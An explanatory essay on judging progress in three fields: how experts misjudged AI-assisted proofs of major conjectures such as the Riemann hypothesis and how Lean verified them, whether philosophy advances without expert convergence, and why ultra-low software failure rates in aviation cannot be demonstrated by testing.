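Mathematicians did better at judging which conjectures are true. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade. In the largest single release, on 6 October, OpenAI published papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. These shares only roughly indicate how often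 experts had favoured the wrong answer, because some problems had no favoured answer.

The solved problems are also a biased sample. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, got results on 372, and claimed full solutions to 63% of those. Experts may have been right about how hard the other roughly 3,600 are.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the solved problems is a statement about the zeta function, which equals

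1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which are points on a plane with a real part and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the real part is always exactly 1/2, so that all these zeros lie on one vertical line. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. If no zero has a real part above θ, the logarithmic integral misses the number of primes below x by roughly x^θ at most. For x = 10^20, that is about 10^10 if θ is 1/2 and 10^18 if θ is 0.9.

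Mathematicians had spent more than a century collecting partial results on the Riemann hypothesis. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line, Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive fraction do, and later work raised the proven fraction to more than five-twelfths. Mathematicians had also confirmed by computer that the first ten trillion zeros are on the line.

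Other results excluded zeros from part of the plane. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved that no zero has a real part of 1, which was enough to show that the logarithmic integral's percentage error approaches zero. Later mathematicians extended the zero-free region slightly to the left of that line, but the added region always narrowed higher up the plane, and nobody could exclude zeros from a strip of fixed width.

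Zero-density bounds limit how many zeros can lie far from the line. In 2024 Larry Guth and James Maynard made the first substantial improvement to one such bound since 1940. Mathematicians could then prove that every interval near x of length about x^0.567 contains the expected number of primes. Previously, the interval had to be about x^0.583 long. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would lower the exponent to just above 0.5.

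OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros from a strip of fixed width. Most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker one, the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Few people had expected a proof soon. The mathematician Tim Santens, whose response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of it as "complete science fiction".

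On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The proof also covers the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are spread among the possible remainders when divided by a fixed number.

### Which earlier work the proofs used

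Mathematicians had long expected a proof of even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. Number theorists who studied OpenAI's proof found that it connects ideas they already had. It relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

The full proof appears to take a different route. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and some standard analysis. The estimate bounds a certain weighted sum over primes by roughly x^(1/2) throughout long ranges of x. The analysis shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would contradict that bound. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either.

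Alpöge says the argument developed from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To limit how many points a curve can have, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point. A polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, so it also limits the number of points. He used derivatives to make the zeros repeat, so his argument, like Sawin and Shusterman's on twin primes, does not carry over directly to whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude avoided this problem by using theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. To handle primes up to x, they chained together about √x lifts.

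The solved analogue was therefore a good guide, although nobody could have known this before someone found a replacement for the derivatives. The Langlands program also did well. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that, on a first look, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the program and on arithmetic geometry. Riemann's problem is 108 years older than Langlands's letter, so it tests the program from outside, as Fermat's Last Theorem did in the 1990s.

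The classical results about zeros were worse signs that a proof was near. The published outline mainly uses theta lifts and methods from algebraic number theory, not larger fractions of zeros on the line or wider zero-free regions. Some of the older results may still appear in the details. They were also valuable for what they showed about primes, but the rise from two-fifths to five-twelfths in the proven fraction of zeros on the line was almost useless for estimating how near a proof was.

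Expert forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were far off until the end. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* recounts an October 2026 podcast in which Terence Tao said that AI could not yet tackle the hypothesis and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later. Zador also recalls that in March, Tao had said such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas, and the prediction about a connection looks about right.

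Zador, who is not a mathematician, tried to measure this breadth by automatically sorting the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, more than those of any other proof, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. These numbers are rough because the sorting relied partly on file names, but they fit one explanation of why experts misjudged the date, which is that the necessary ideas existed but no single person knew enough of them to see that they fitted together.

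### A promising route and a false conjecture

Experts had a much better sense of the route to a solution in fluid dynamics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which is called blowup. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method of building flows that blow up by adding ever smaller ripples. The existing flow amplifies each ripple until it dominates, and then the next one takes over. However, their method required an outside force on the fluid that was not perfectly smooth.

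In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to extend the method to smooth forces for several related equations. Tao (2026) describes the method as one of the major promising approaches. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. They had a computer construct an approximate flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao notes that this was also one of the approaches people had expected to work.

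Most mathematicians misjudged the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and in 1946 he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him. They had known since 1984 that the number grows no faster than n^(4/3), and they hoped to lower the exponent to 1. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports. The 1984 bound is still correct, but the exponent cannot be lowered to 1, so anyone who measured progress by the gap between 4/3 and 1 overestimated how much the bound could be improved.

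### What a proof checker settles

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable paper. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier for such cases: whether the formal statement matches the problem people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

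Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" in the proof. Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1.48 million definitions and lemmas that the theorems rely on. The formal statement was already in Lean's library, so Alpöge could not have tailored it to his proof.

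Much of the code was unnecessary. *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想* (王, 2026) reports that Buzzard found long, pointless detours in the model's code. Hundreds of volunteers began trimming it, but on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic overtook them with versions of 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the shortest version through six kernels, and all accepted it.

Proof-checking software matters more when readers have less time to check proofs themselves. Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, which Retraction Watch attributed to a sign error, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs on that scale are normal in research mathematics.

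The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Many mathematicians contributed to its proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. They announced it complete in the early 1980s, but specialists did not fill one large gap until 2004. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used dozens of AI agents to produce a computer-checked version in 24 days. This exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the theorem that mathematicians had trusted for decades was correct.

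Without a proof checker, experts can disagree about a proof for years. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c, such as 3 + 125 = 128. It implies that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, which in this example is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of more than 500 pages in 2012. After visiting him in 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported that one essential step, Corollary 3.12, had no valid justification, and Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. His own institute's journal published the proof in 2021, but few number theorists outside his circle accepted it. To formalise the proof, someone would have had to spell out the disputed step in full, and the two sides could not agree on how to do that.

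People could be surer of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's release, which nobody had read, than of a long draft written by a person. On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) does not take those reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

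### True, but not yet understood

The Lean community established within a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but explaining why is taking longer. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with AI models in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the hypothesis from 13 other statements that it does not prove outright. By contrast, number theorists had explained the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks.

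The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, called the proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Brian Conrad went further and called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage, a number theorist, disagrees. He thinks Alpöge was right not to throw this proof away, now that a proof can exist without its author understanding it. A reader of his blog added that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either.

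A stronger argument against such releases concerns the purpose of problems. In September, before anyone had settled Navier–Stokes, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers already simulate fluids well without knowing whether blowup occurs, and that the problem was valuable mainly for the new ideas people would develop by working on it. He feared that a largely AI-generated solution might answer the question but spoil it as a source of further advances.

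One way to check whether people have understood a proof is to count the uses they find for it. The unit distance counterexample does well on this test. Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved it, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results, they would find many new uses for them. He adds that AI models might do this work instead, in which case new applications would no longer show that any person had understood the proofs.

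## Can philosophy progress if philosophers do not come to agree?

Philosophers rarely get to learn whose judgement was right the way mathematicians do when someone proves an open conjecture. Philosophers still argue about free will, the existence of God and the relation between mind and body, and no experiment is likely to settle these questions soon. But outsiders can at least observe whether philosophers are coming to agree, so critics of philosophy often measure its progress by convergence, meaning growing agreement among a field's experts on the answer to a question.

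### Chalmers's comparison with the sciences

Chalmers (2015), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, accepts that philosophy makes some progress and asks why it doesn't make more. He measures progress by collective convergence to the truth on big questions, such as how we know about the external world. He would assess convergence over a period by comparing how far philosophers agreed at its start and at its end. His benchmark is the hard sciences, which he defines as mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

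He argues that philosophers have converged less than scientists on any answers, true or false, and so have presumably converged less on true ones. That inference would fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, which he thinks is unlikely. So the argument depends mainly on whether philosophers have converged less.

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 problems for the coming century. Chalmers counts about ten as clearly solved and seven as partly solved. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert chose problems that he thought mathematicians could solve, while Russell was introducing general readers to questions that had been open for centuries.

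Chalmers attributes the difference in agreement between mathematics and philosophy to the arguments each field can offer. Anyone who accepts the axioms of mathematics has to accept a theorem proved from them. A philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject one of the premises without much embarrassment, so a good argument tends to leave both sides with more sophisticated versions of what they already believed.

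Chalmers also considers seven deeper explanations for the lack of agreement. Questions may leave philosophy once someone finds a way to settle them. Some may have no objective answer, and in some disputes people may be using the same word for different things. Philosophical claims may be unusually far from any data. The profession may reward dissent, human minds may be badly suited to philosophy, and evolution may not have favoured the ability to do it. Chalmers thinks that all seven may be partly right, but that they leave out what is special about philosophical questions. For example, geneticists also have reputations to protect, yet they agreed on the results of the human genome project.

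### The PhilPapers surveys

Chalmers's most detailed evidence is a survey that he and David Bourget ran in November 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. They put 30 questions, each with two to four possible answers, to philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking world. Of those invited, 931 (about 47%) replied. On 23 of the 30 questions, fewer than 60% accepted or leaned towards the leading view.

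| Question | Leading view in 2009 | Share of all respondents | Share of those who chose a listed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 82% | 90% |
| God | Atheism | 73% | 83% |
| Free will | It is compatible with determinism | 59% | 69% |
| Mind | It is physical | 57% | 68% |
| Ethics | There are moral facts | 56% | 67% |
| Right action | It depends on duties | 26% | 38% |

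The last column leaves out everyone who answered "other", including people who did not know the issue or found the question unclear. With those answers excluded, the leading view falls below 60% on about 13 questions instead of 23. This overstates agreement, because some of the "other" answers were real alternatives. But by either count, philosophers agree much less on these questions than chemists do about the periodic table.

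A single survey cannot show convergence, which is a change over time. Chalmers says he would ideally have similar surveys of philosophy and the sciences from 1809 and 1909. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a second survey from 2020, which at least allows a comparison across eleven years. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received 40 of the 100 questions. Each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of the respondents and to anyone who chose to answer more. Specialists in metaphysics and the theory of knowledge were over-represented by about half, but correcting for specialism and gender changed few results by more than three percentage points.

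The new survey repeated all 30 original questions. To make the results comparable, Bourget and Chalmers used only replies from 100 departments similar to those surveyed in 2009. They measured each view's gain or loss relative to the average for all answers to the same question. The largest shift was a 7.5-point loss for the view that the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every conversation. Non-classical logic gained 6.7 points, and the view that free will is compatible with determinism gained 3.5.

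People who answered both surveys had changed their minds very little, with most shifts under two points. In *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton found that no already leading view had gained more than 2.1 percentage points among the same people. Some of the change in departments therefore came from new staff. For example, departments moved towards the view that we can know some things independently of experience, while the people who answered twice moved slightly away from it. A view can become more common in this way without persuading anyone who rejected it.

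In 2020, 42% of respondents thought philosophy had made a lot of progress, 47% a little, and only 4% none.

### Questions that drop off the list

Disagreement about today's big questions may show only that philosophers stop calling a question big once they have settled it. Suppose that in 1909 they had 20 big unsettled questions, and that over the next century they settled eight and took up eight new ones. In 2009 they would again have 20 unsettled questions, although they had answered 40% of the original list. Settled questions can also leave philosophy altogether. Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all grew partly out of philosophy, and some questions that were once philosophical now belong to those fields.

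Chalmers avoids this selection effect by counting only questions that were big at the start of the period. He also suggests starting the period in 1809 or 1909, after physics had become a separate subject. He argues that the fields that left philosophy later took only a small share of the big questions with them, and that the new sciences did not always answer the questions they inherited. Psychologists, for example, have not settled how the mind is related to the body.

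This is the right way to count, but nobody has the old surveys it requires. The 2009 questions were a modern selection, so they are open to the bias Chalmers wants to avoid. He names eight that were also big questions in the past, and the leading view reached 60% on only two of them, God and the external world. That supports his claim, but he chose the eight with hindsight.

His method also requires us to recognise the same question in different centuries. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar, who calls himself a reasonable optimist, thinks we often fail to do this. As Dellsén and colleagues summarise his view, philosophers have agreed on answers to many earlier big questions, but new problems with the same names have replaced them. There have been several mind–body problems, and philosophers agree on how to solve at least some of them. For example, in one seventeenth-century version, the problem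 was how a soul that takes up no space could move a body, when bodies were thought to move only if something touched them. Physicists gave up that account of motion long ago, so nobody now has to answer the question in that form, though courses on "the mind–body problem" continue.

Stoljar's account could make progress too easy to find, because an optimist can always describe a surviving problem as a new one. Slezak objects in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind have remained essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. To settle whether a problem is new, historians would have to write out the earlier and later questions in full and check whether an answer to one would also answer the other.

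Eric Dietrich denies that philosophy has made any progress. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where the physics lectures would astonish him but he could soon join a discussion of metaphysics. The example illustrates well how long the topics have lasted. But Aristotle might recognise a topic without knowing which answers to it had failed since his death, and he would need to learn a lot of modern logic to understand why some of them failed.

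### Does progress require agreement?

Philosophers may have made progress even if they have not come to agree. In the sixteenth century nearly all European astronomers agreed that the sun went round the earth. After Copernicus some of them changed their minds, so agreement fell even though more of them were right. Anyone who measured progress by agreement alone would have recorded a decline.

Dellsén and colleagues suggest that a field makes progress on a question when its experts' answers become closer to the truth on average, whether or not the experts agree. They also object to any fixed threshold for consensus. If the threshold is 80%, a rise in support for the true answer from 75% to 85% counts as progress but an equal rise from 65% to 75% does not, and it is hard to see why.

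On their other account, a field makes progress when it publishes something that puts people in a position to understand more. Suppose a philosopher publishes a clear and correct explanation of what makes actions right, and every other specialist rejects it. This would still be progress, because readers could use the explanation to understand morality better. No one needs to have shown that it is correct, since Dellsén and colleagues regard evidence and argument as ways of bringing about progress, not as part of progress itself. They point out that a field with a terrible record might finally find the right answer before anyone had good reason to trust it.

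If Dellsén and colleagues are right, disagreement among philosophers does not show that philosophy has failed to progress. But they concede that disagreement makes it harder to tell which developments are progress. This difficulty matters to anyone who has to decide which work to fund or rely on. An outsider who sees five groups defending five answers cannot tell which group has moved closer to the truth, even if one of them has.

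### When agreement is poor evidence

Agreement is useful as a sign of progress only if people tend to agree on true answers. *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith, 2024) examines this assumption with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty. If 101 people each have a 60% chance, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often.

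Smith doubts that philosophers reliably do better than chance on questions they already have strong convictions about. In a 1979 experiment, psychologists showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Later research found that intelligent people were no less prone to this bias. If philosophers reason this way, a majority will tend to be right only if most of them started out right. Smith concludes that agreement among philosophers on a given question is generally no reason to believe their answer. She thinks scientists avoid this problem largely because they agree more about what counts as evidence and can collect data that settle a dispute.

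She is less worried about independence, since philosophers seldom adopt a view just because a famous colleague holds it. But one of her own examples suggests she should worry more. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. W. V. Quine, the distinction's most famous critic, taught at Harvard, and Chalmers also thinks Quine's influence on graduate students helped to make it unpopular. Each student may have weighed the arguments carefully and still reached the conclusion common at their university. As with teams of codebreakers who learned from the same textbooks, a hundred such opinions provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

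Deference creates a similar difficulty. In the 2026 draft paper *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, Ross points out that philosophers now divide their work into thousands of narrow papers, as scientists do, but remain reluctant to take one another's conclusions on trust. He argues that such trust is reasonable within a research programme whose members share methods and assumptions, and that one such group could come to know the answer to a big question while the rest of the profession disagreed. He admits that any particular philosopher is unlikely to be in the right group. Trust makes this division of labour efficient, but it also makes the group's agreement weaker evidence, because many members may be repeating a result that only one of them checked. People who reject the group's assumptions are also unlikely to join it, so its agreement on those assumptions is very weak evidence that they are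 true.

Smith's conclusion is probably too strong for cases where people change their minds against their own inclinations. Frank Jackson became famous for an argument that the mind is not wholly physical, but later rejected it, which loyalty to his earlier view cannot explain. If many philosophers who started on opposite sides came to accept the same answer, their agreement would be better evidence for it than agreement among an equally large majority who had believed it since they were students. Surveys that follow the same people over time can detect such changes, but so far they have found few.

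### What philosophers can agree on

Philosophers find it easiest to agree that a particular thesis is false. For much of the twentieth century, a standard definition of knowledge was true belief with good justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described a man, Smith, who has excellent evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for. Smith has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was justified and true, but most philosophers would say it was not knowledge.

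A single such case refutes a definition, just as a single attack refutes a claim that a cipher is secure. Chalmers gives Gettier's result as an example of something philosophers have largely converged on. Yet Bourget and Chalmers report that 24% of those who answered the 2020 survey's question about the definition of knowledge still accepted or leaned towards justified true belief. Another 32% preferred a different analysis, and 31% thought that knowledge has no analysis. Some of the 24% may have had in mind a stricter kind of justification that Smith lacks, but the survey had no question about this.

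Three claims are inconsistent: that justified true belief is always knowledge, that Smith has a justified true belief in Gettier's 1963 example, and that his belief is not knowledge. Anyone who defines knowledge as justified true belief therefore has to reject one of the other two claims. People on every side can agree about that, and few philosophers had noticed before Gettier's paper that they had to choose.

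Philosophers can also agree that they need a distinction. When Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly all of them accept, one suggestion was Saul Kripke's argument that people can discover some necessary truths only by experience. Chemists had to investigate water to learn that it is H₂O, but if Kripke is right, nothing made of anything else could have been water. Many earlier philosophers had assumed that necessary truths were just those people could know without investigating the world.

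Most of the other suggestions were arguments against a view. Logical behaviourists, for example, held that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, but a perfect actor could have those dispositions and feel nothing. Smith's account of bias may help explain why philosophers agree more easily here. People are less likely to start with strong convictions about a narrow, technical thesis than about God or how to live, although a philosopher may become attached to almost any thesis early in their career.

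Such refutations seldom eliminate a general theory. Simple utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, which seems to imply that a surgeon should kill one healthy person if the organs would save five others. Many philosophers think this refutes the simple version, but some utilitarians reply that people should normally follow rules that forbid such killings, because following them produces more happiness in the long run. Chalmers describes this as progress by elimination, in which philosophers rule out a small part of the possible answers at a time. Nobody knows how many versions of utilitarianism there are, so the number already refuted does not show how close philosophers are to deciding whether any version is true.

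## How can anyone show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours?

Aviation engineers want to rule out flight computer failures so rare that no test is likely to show one. Unlike philosophers, who often disagree about what would make an answer right, they rarely disagree about what counts as failure, because everyone agrees that a flight computer has failed if it brings down the aircraft.

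### Where the figure comes from

British regulators arrived at one in a billion from their work on certifying Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, recounts their reasoning. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share:

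10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) considers a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each of the 100 possible failures were as likely as the limit allows, we would expect one catastrophe in the life of the fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each failure would then have about a 10% chance of ever happening, and we would expect about ten catastrophes from all 100 together.

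The FAA wants evidence that a catastrophic failure will not happen at all in the life of an aircraft type, and does not treat one failure in a billion hours as a target accident rate. It does not accept a calculated probability of 10^-9 per hour if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

### How long a test would take

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of passing:

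e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = (log 20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

Showing that the rate is below 10^-x therefore takes about 3 × 10^x hours without a failure. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives a figure of 4.6 × 10^x hours for 99% confidence. For a rate of 10^-4, the test takes 30,000 hours, which ten machines could complete in about four months. For a rate of 10^-9, it takes three billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines running side by side.

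The calculation also assumes that test inputs arrive exactly as they will in service and that testers notice every failure. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Years of testing with GPS available would not have revealed the dependence.

Engineers can now run many more tests by simulating the system on fast computers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has shifted the limits. But engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each output is right.

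Bayesian statistics leads to much the same conclusion. A Bayesian starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as evidence comes in. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing about the system and gives every failure rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

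After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. It must already have run for a billion hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

Engineers know something about the systems they build, so Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone must have believed before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the person must have already put that chance at 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

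### Why debugging slows down

Engineers can repair each fault that testing reveals and estimate the program's current reliability from the improvement so far, without waiting for a test run free of failures. Statisticians call this reliability growth modelling. Littlewood and Strigini applied it to test records from a military-style command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Testing time per unit of mean time |
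|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | about 70 |

The testing that produced the first 40 failures brought the mean time to the next failure to 289 units. The testing between the 100th and 130th failures took five times as long and raised that mean by 278 units.

Testing and repairing a program brings diminishing returns because some faults cause failures much more often than others. Suppose one fault causes a failure every ten hours on average and another every 10,000 hours. Testers will almost certainly find the more frequent fault first, and repairing it makes the program about a thousand times more reliable. Finding the other fault will then take about a thousand times as long. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about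 once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and in some large systems a repair eventually became as likely to do harm as good.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed that each would keep improving at the observed rate. Even then, finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach the target failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

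### Programs that fail together

For physical parts, engineers can calculate a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by multiplying larger numbers that they can measure. Suppose a main valve fails once in a million hours, and its backup is stuck, without anyone knowing, for a thousandth of the time. If the two failures are independent, both valves will be out of action about once in a billion hours. Hidden failures like the stuck valve have contributed to accidents, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that set new limits on them.

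Running two copies of a program doesn't protect against a fault in it, because both copies have the fault. Some engineers therefore proposed that three teams write separate versions and that a computer take the majority answer. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version were wrong once in a million runs and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion runs, or about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. If the errors were not independent, the system could fail in as many as 1% of hours.

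In the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers can make similar mistakes even if they never speak to one another, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in 10,000.

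Engineers cannot rule out such joint failures by testing, because the dangerous ones are also too rare to show up in tests. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the versions failed independently would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Studies cited in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) suggest that using separate versions improves reliability by a factor of 100 at most.

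### What certifiers accept instead

Since nobody can test complex software enough to show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, certifiers look at how its developers made it. DO-178C, the current version of the main guidance for airborne software, sets levels of rigour according to how much harm a failure could do. Rushby counts 66 objectives in the previous version, DO-178B, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 65 for the next level down, and 57 for the level below that. The objectives include checking the code against its requirements and testing it thoroughly. At the top level, for example, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

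These levels correspond to permitted failure rates of roughly 10^-9, 10^-7 and 10^-5. Rushby asks why meeting eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable, and why meeting one more should make it another hundred times more reliable. More checking plausibly finds more faults, but he sees no evidence linking the objectives to those failure rates.

Developers can also point to operating history. This is good evidence if the old and new uses are alike, but nobody has a reliable measure of how alike two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. If we know nothing else about the method, the chance that the next project will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. If success means meeting the 10^-9 target, nobody could have confirmed that the first ten projects succeeded.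 Littlewood and Strigini also mention Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Some industries ask for a safety case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The claim that an aircraft's brakes will work on landing might depend on claims about the sensors, the software and the power supply, each supported by its own tests or proofs. A reviewer can then see which assumption to challenge. But the argument will leave out any hazard that the engineer overlooked.

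Aviation's software guidance in 1993 described good practice but set no numerical requirement, on the grounds that no available method could estimate the chance of remaining errors with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that year that certifiers were demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting an insufficient substitute for evidence of it. Some people called this objection a caricature.

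The FAA's main defence is that aircraft certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Bishop shows that their record is far better than testing alone could have demonstrated. At best, testing can demonstrate a rate of about one catastrophic failure in 10,000 hours. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed that often, there would be 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year worldwide, based on Bishop's figure of 50 million flight hours. The accident statistics Bishop cites show around 40 a year from all causes. If systems still caused a tenth of these, as the British regulators had assumed, they would account for four a year. The 10^-9 limit would allow about five.

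That is good evidence that the industry makes reliable systems, but much weaker evidence that any new system is reliable. Even a system fitted to every airliner in the world would take 60 years at that rate to accumulate three billion flight hours.

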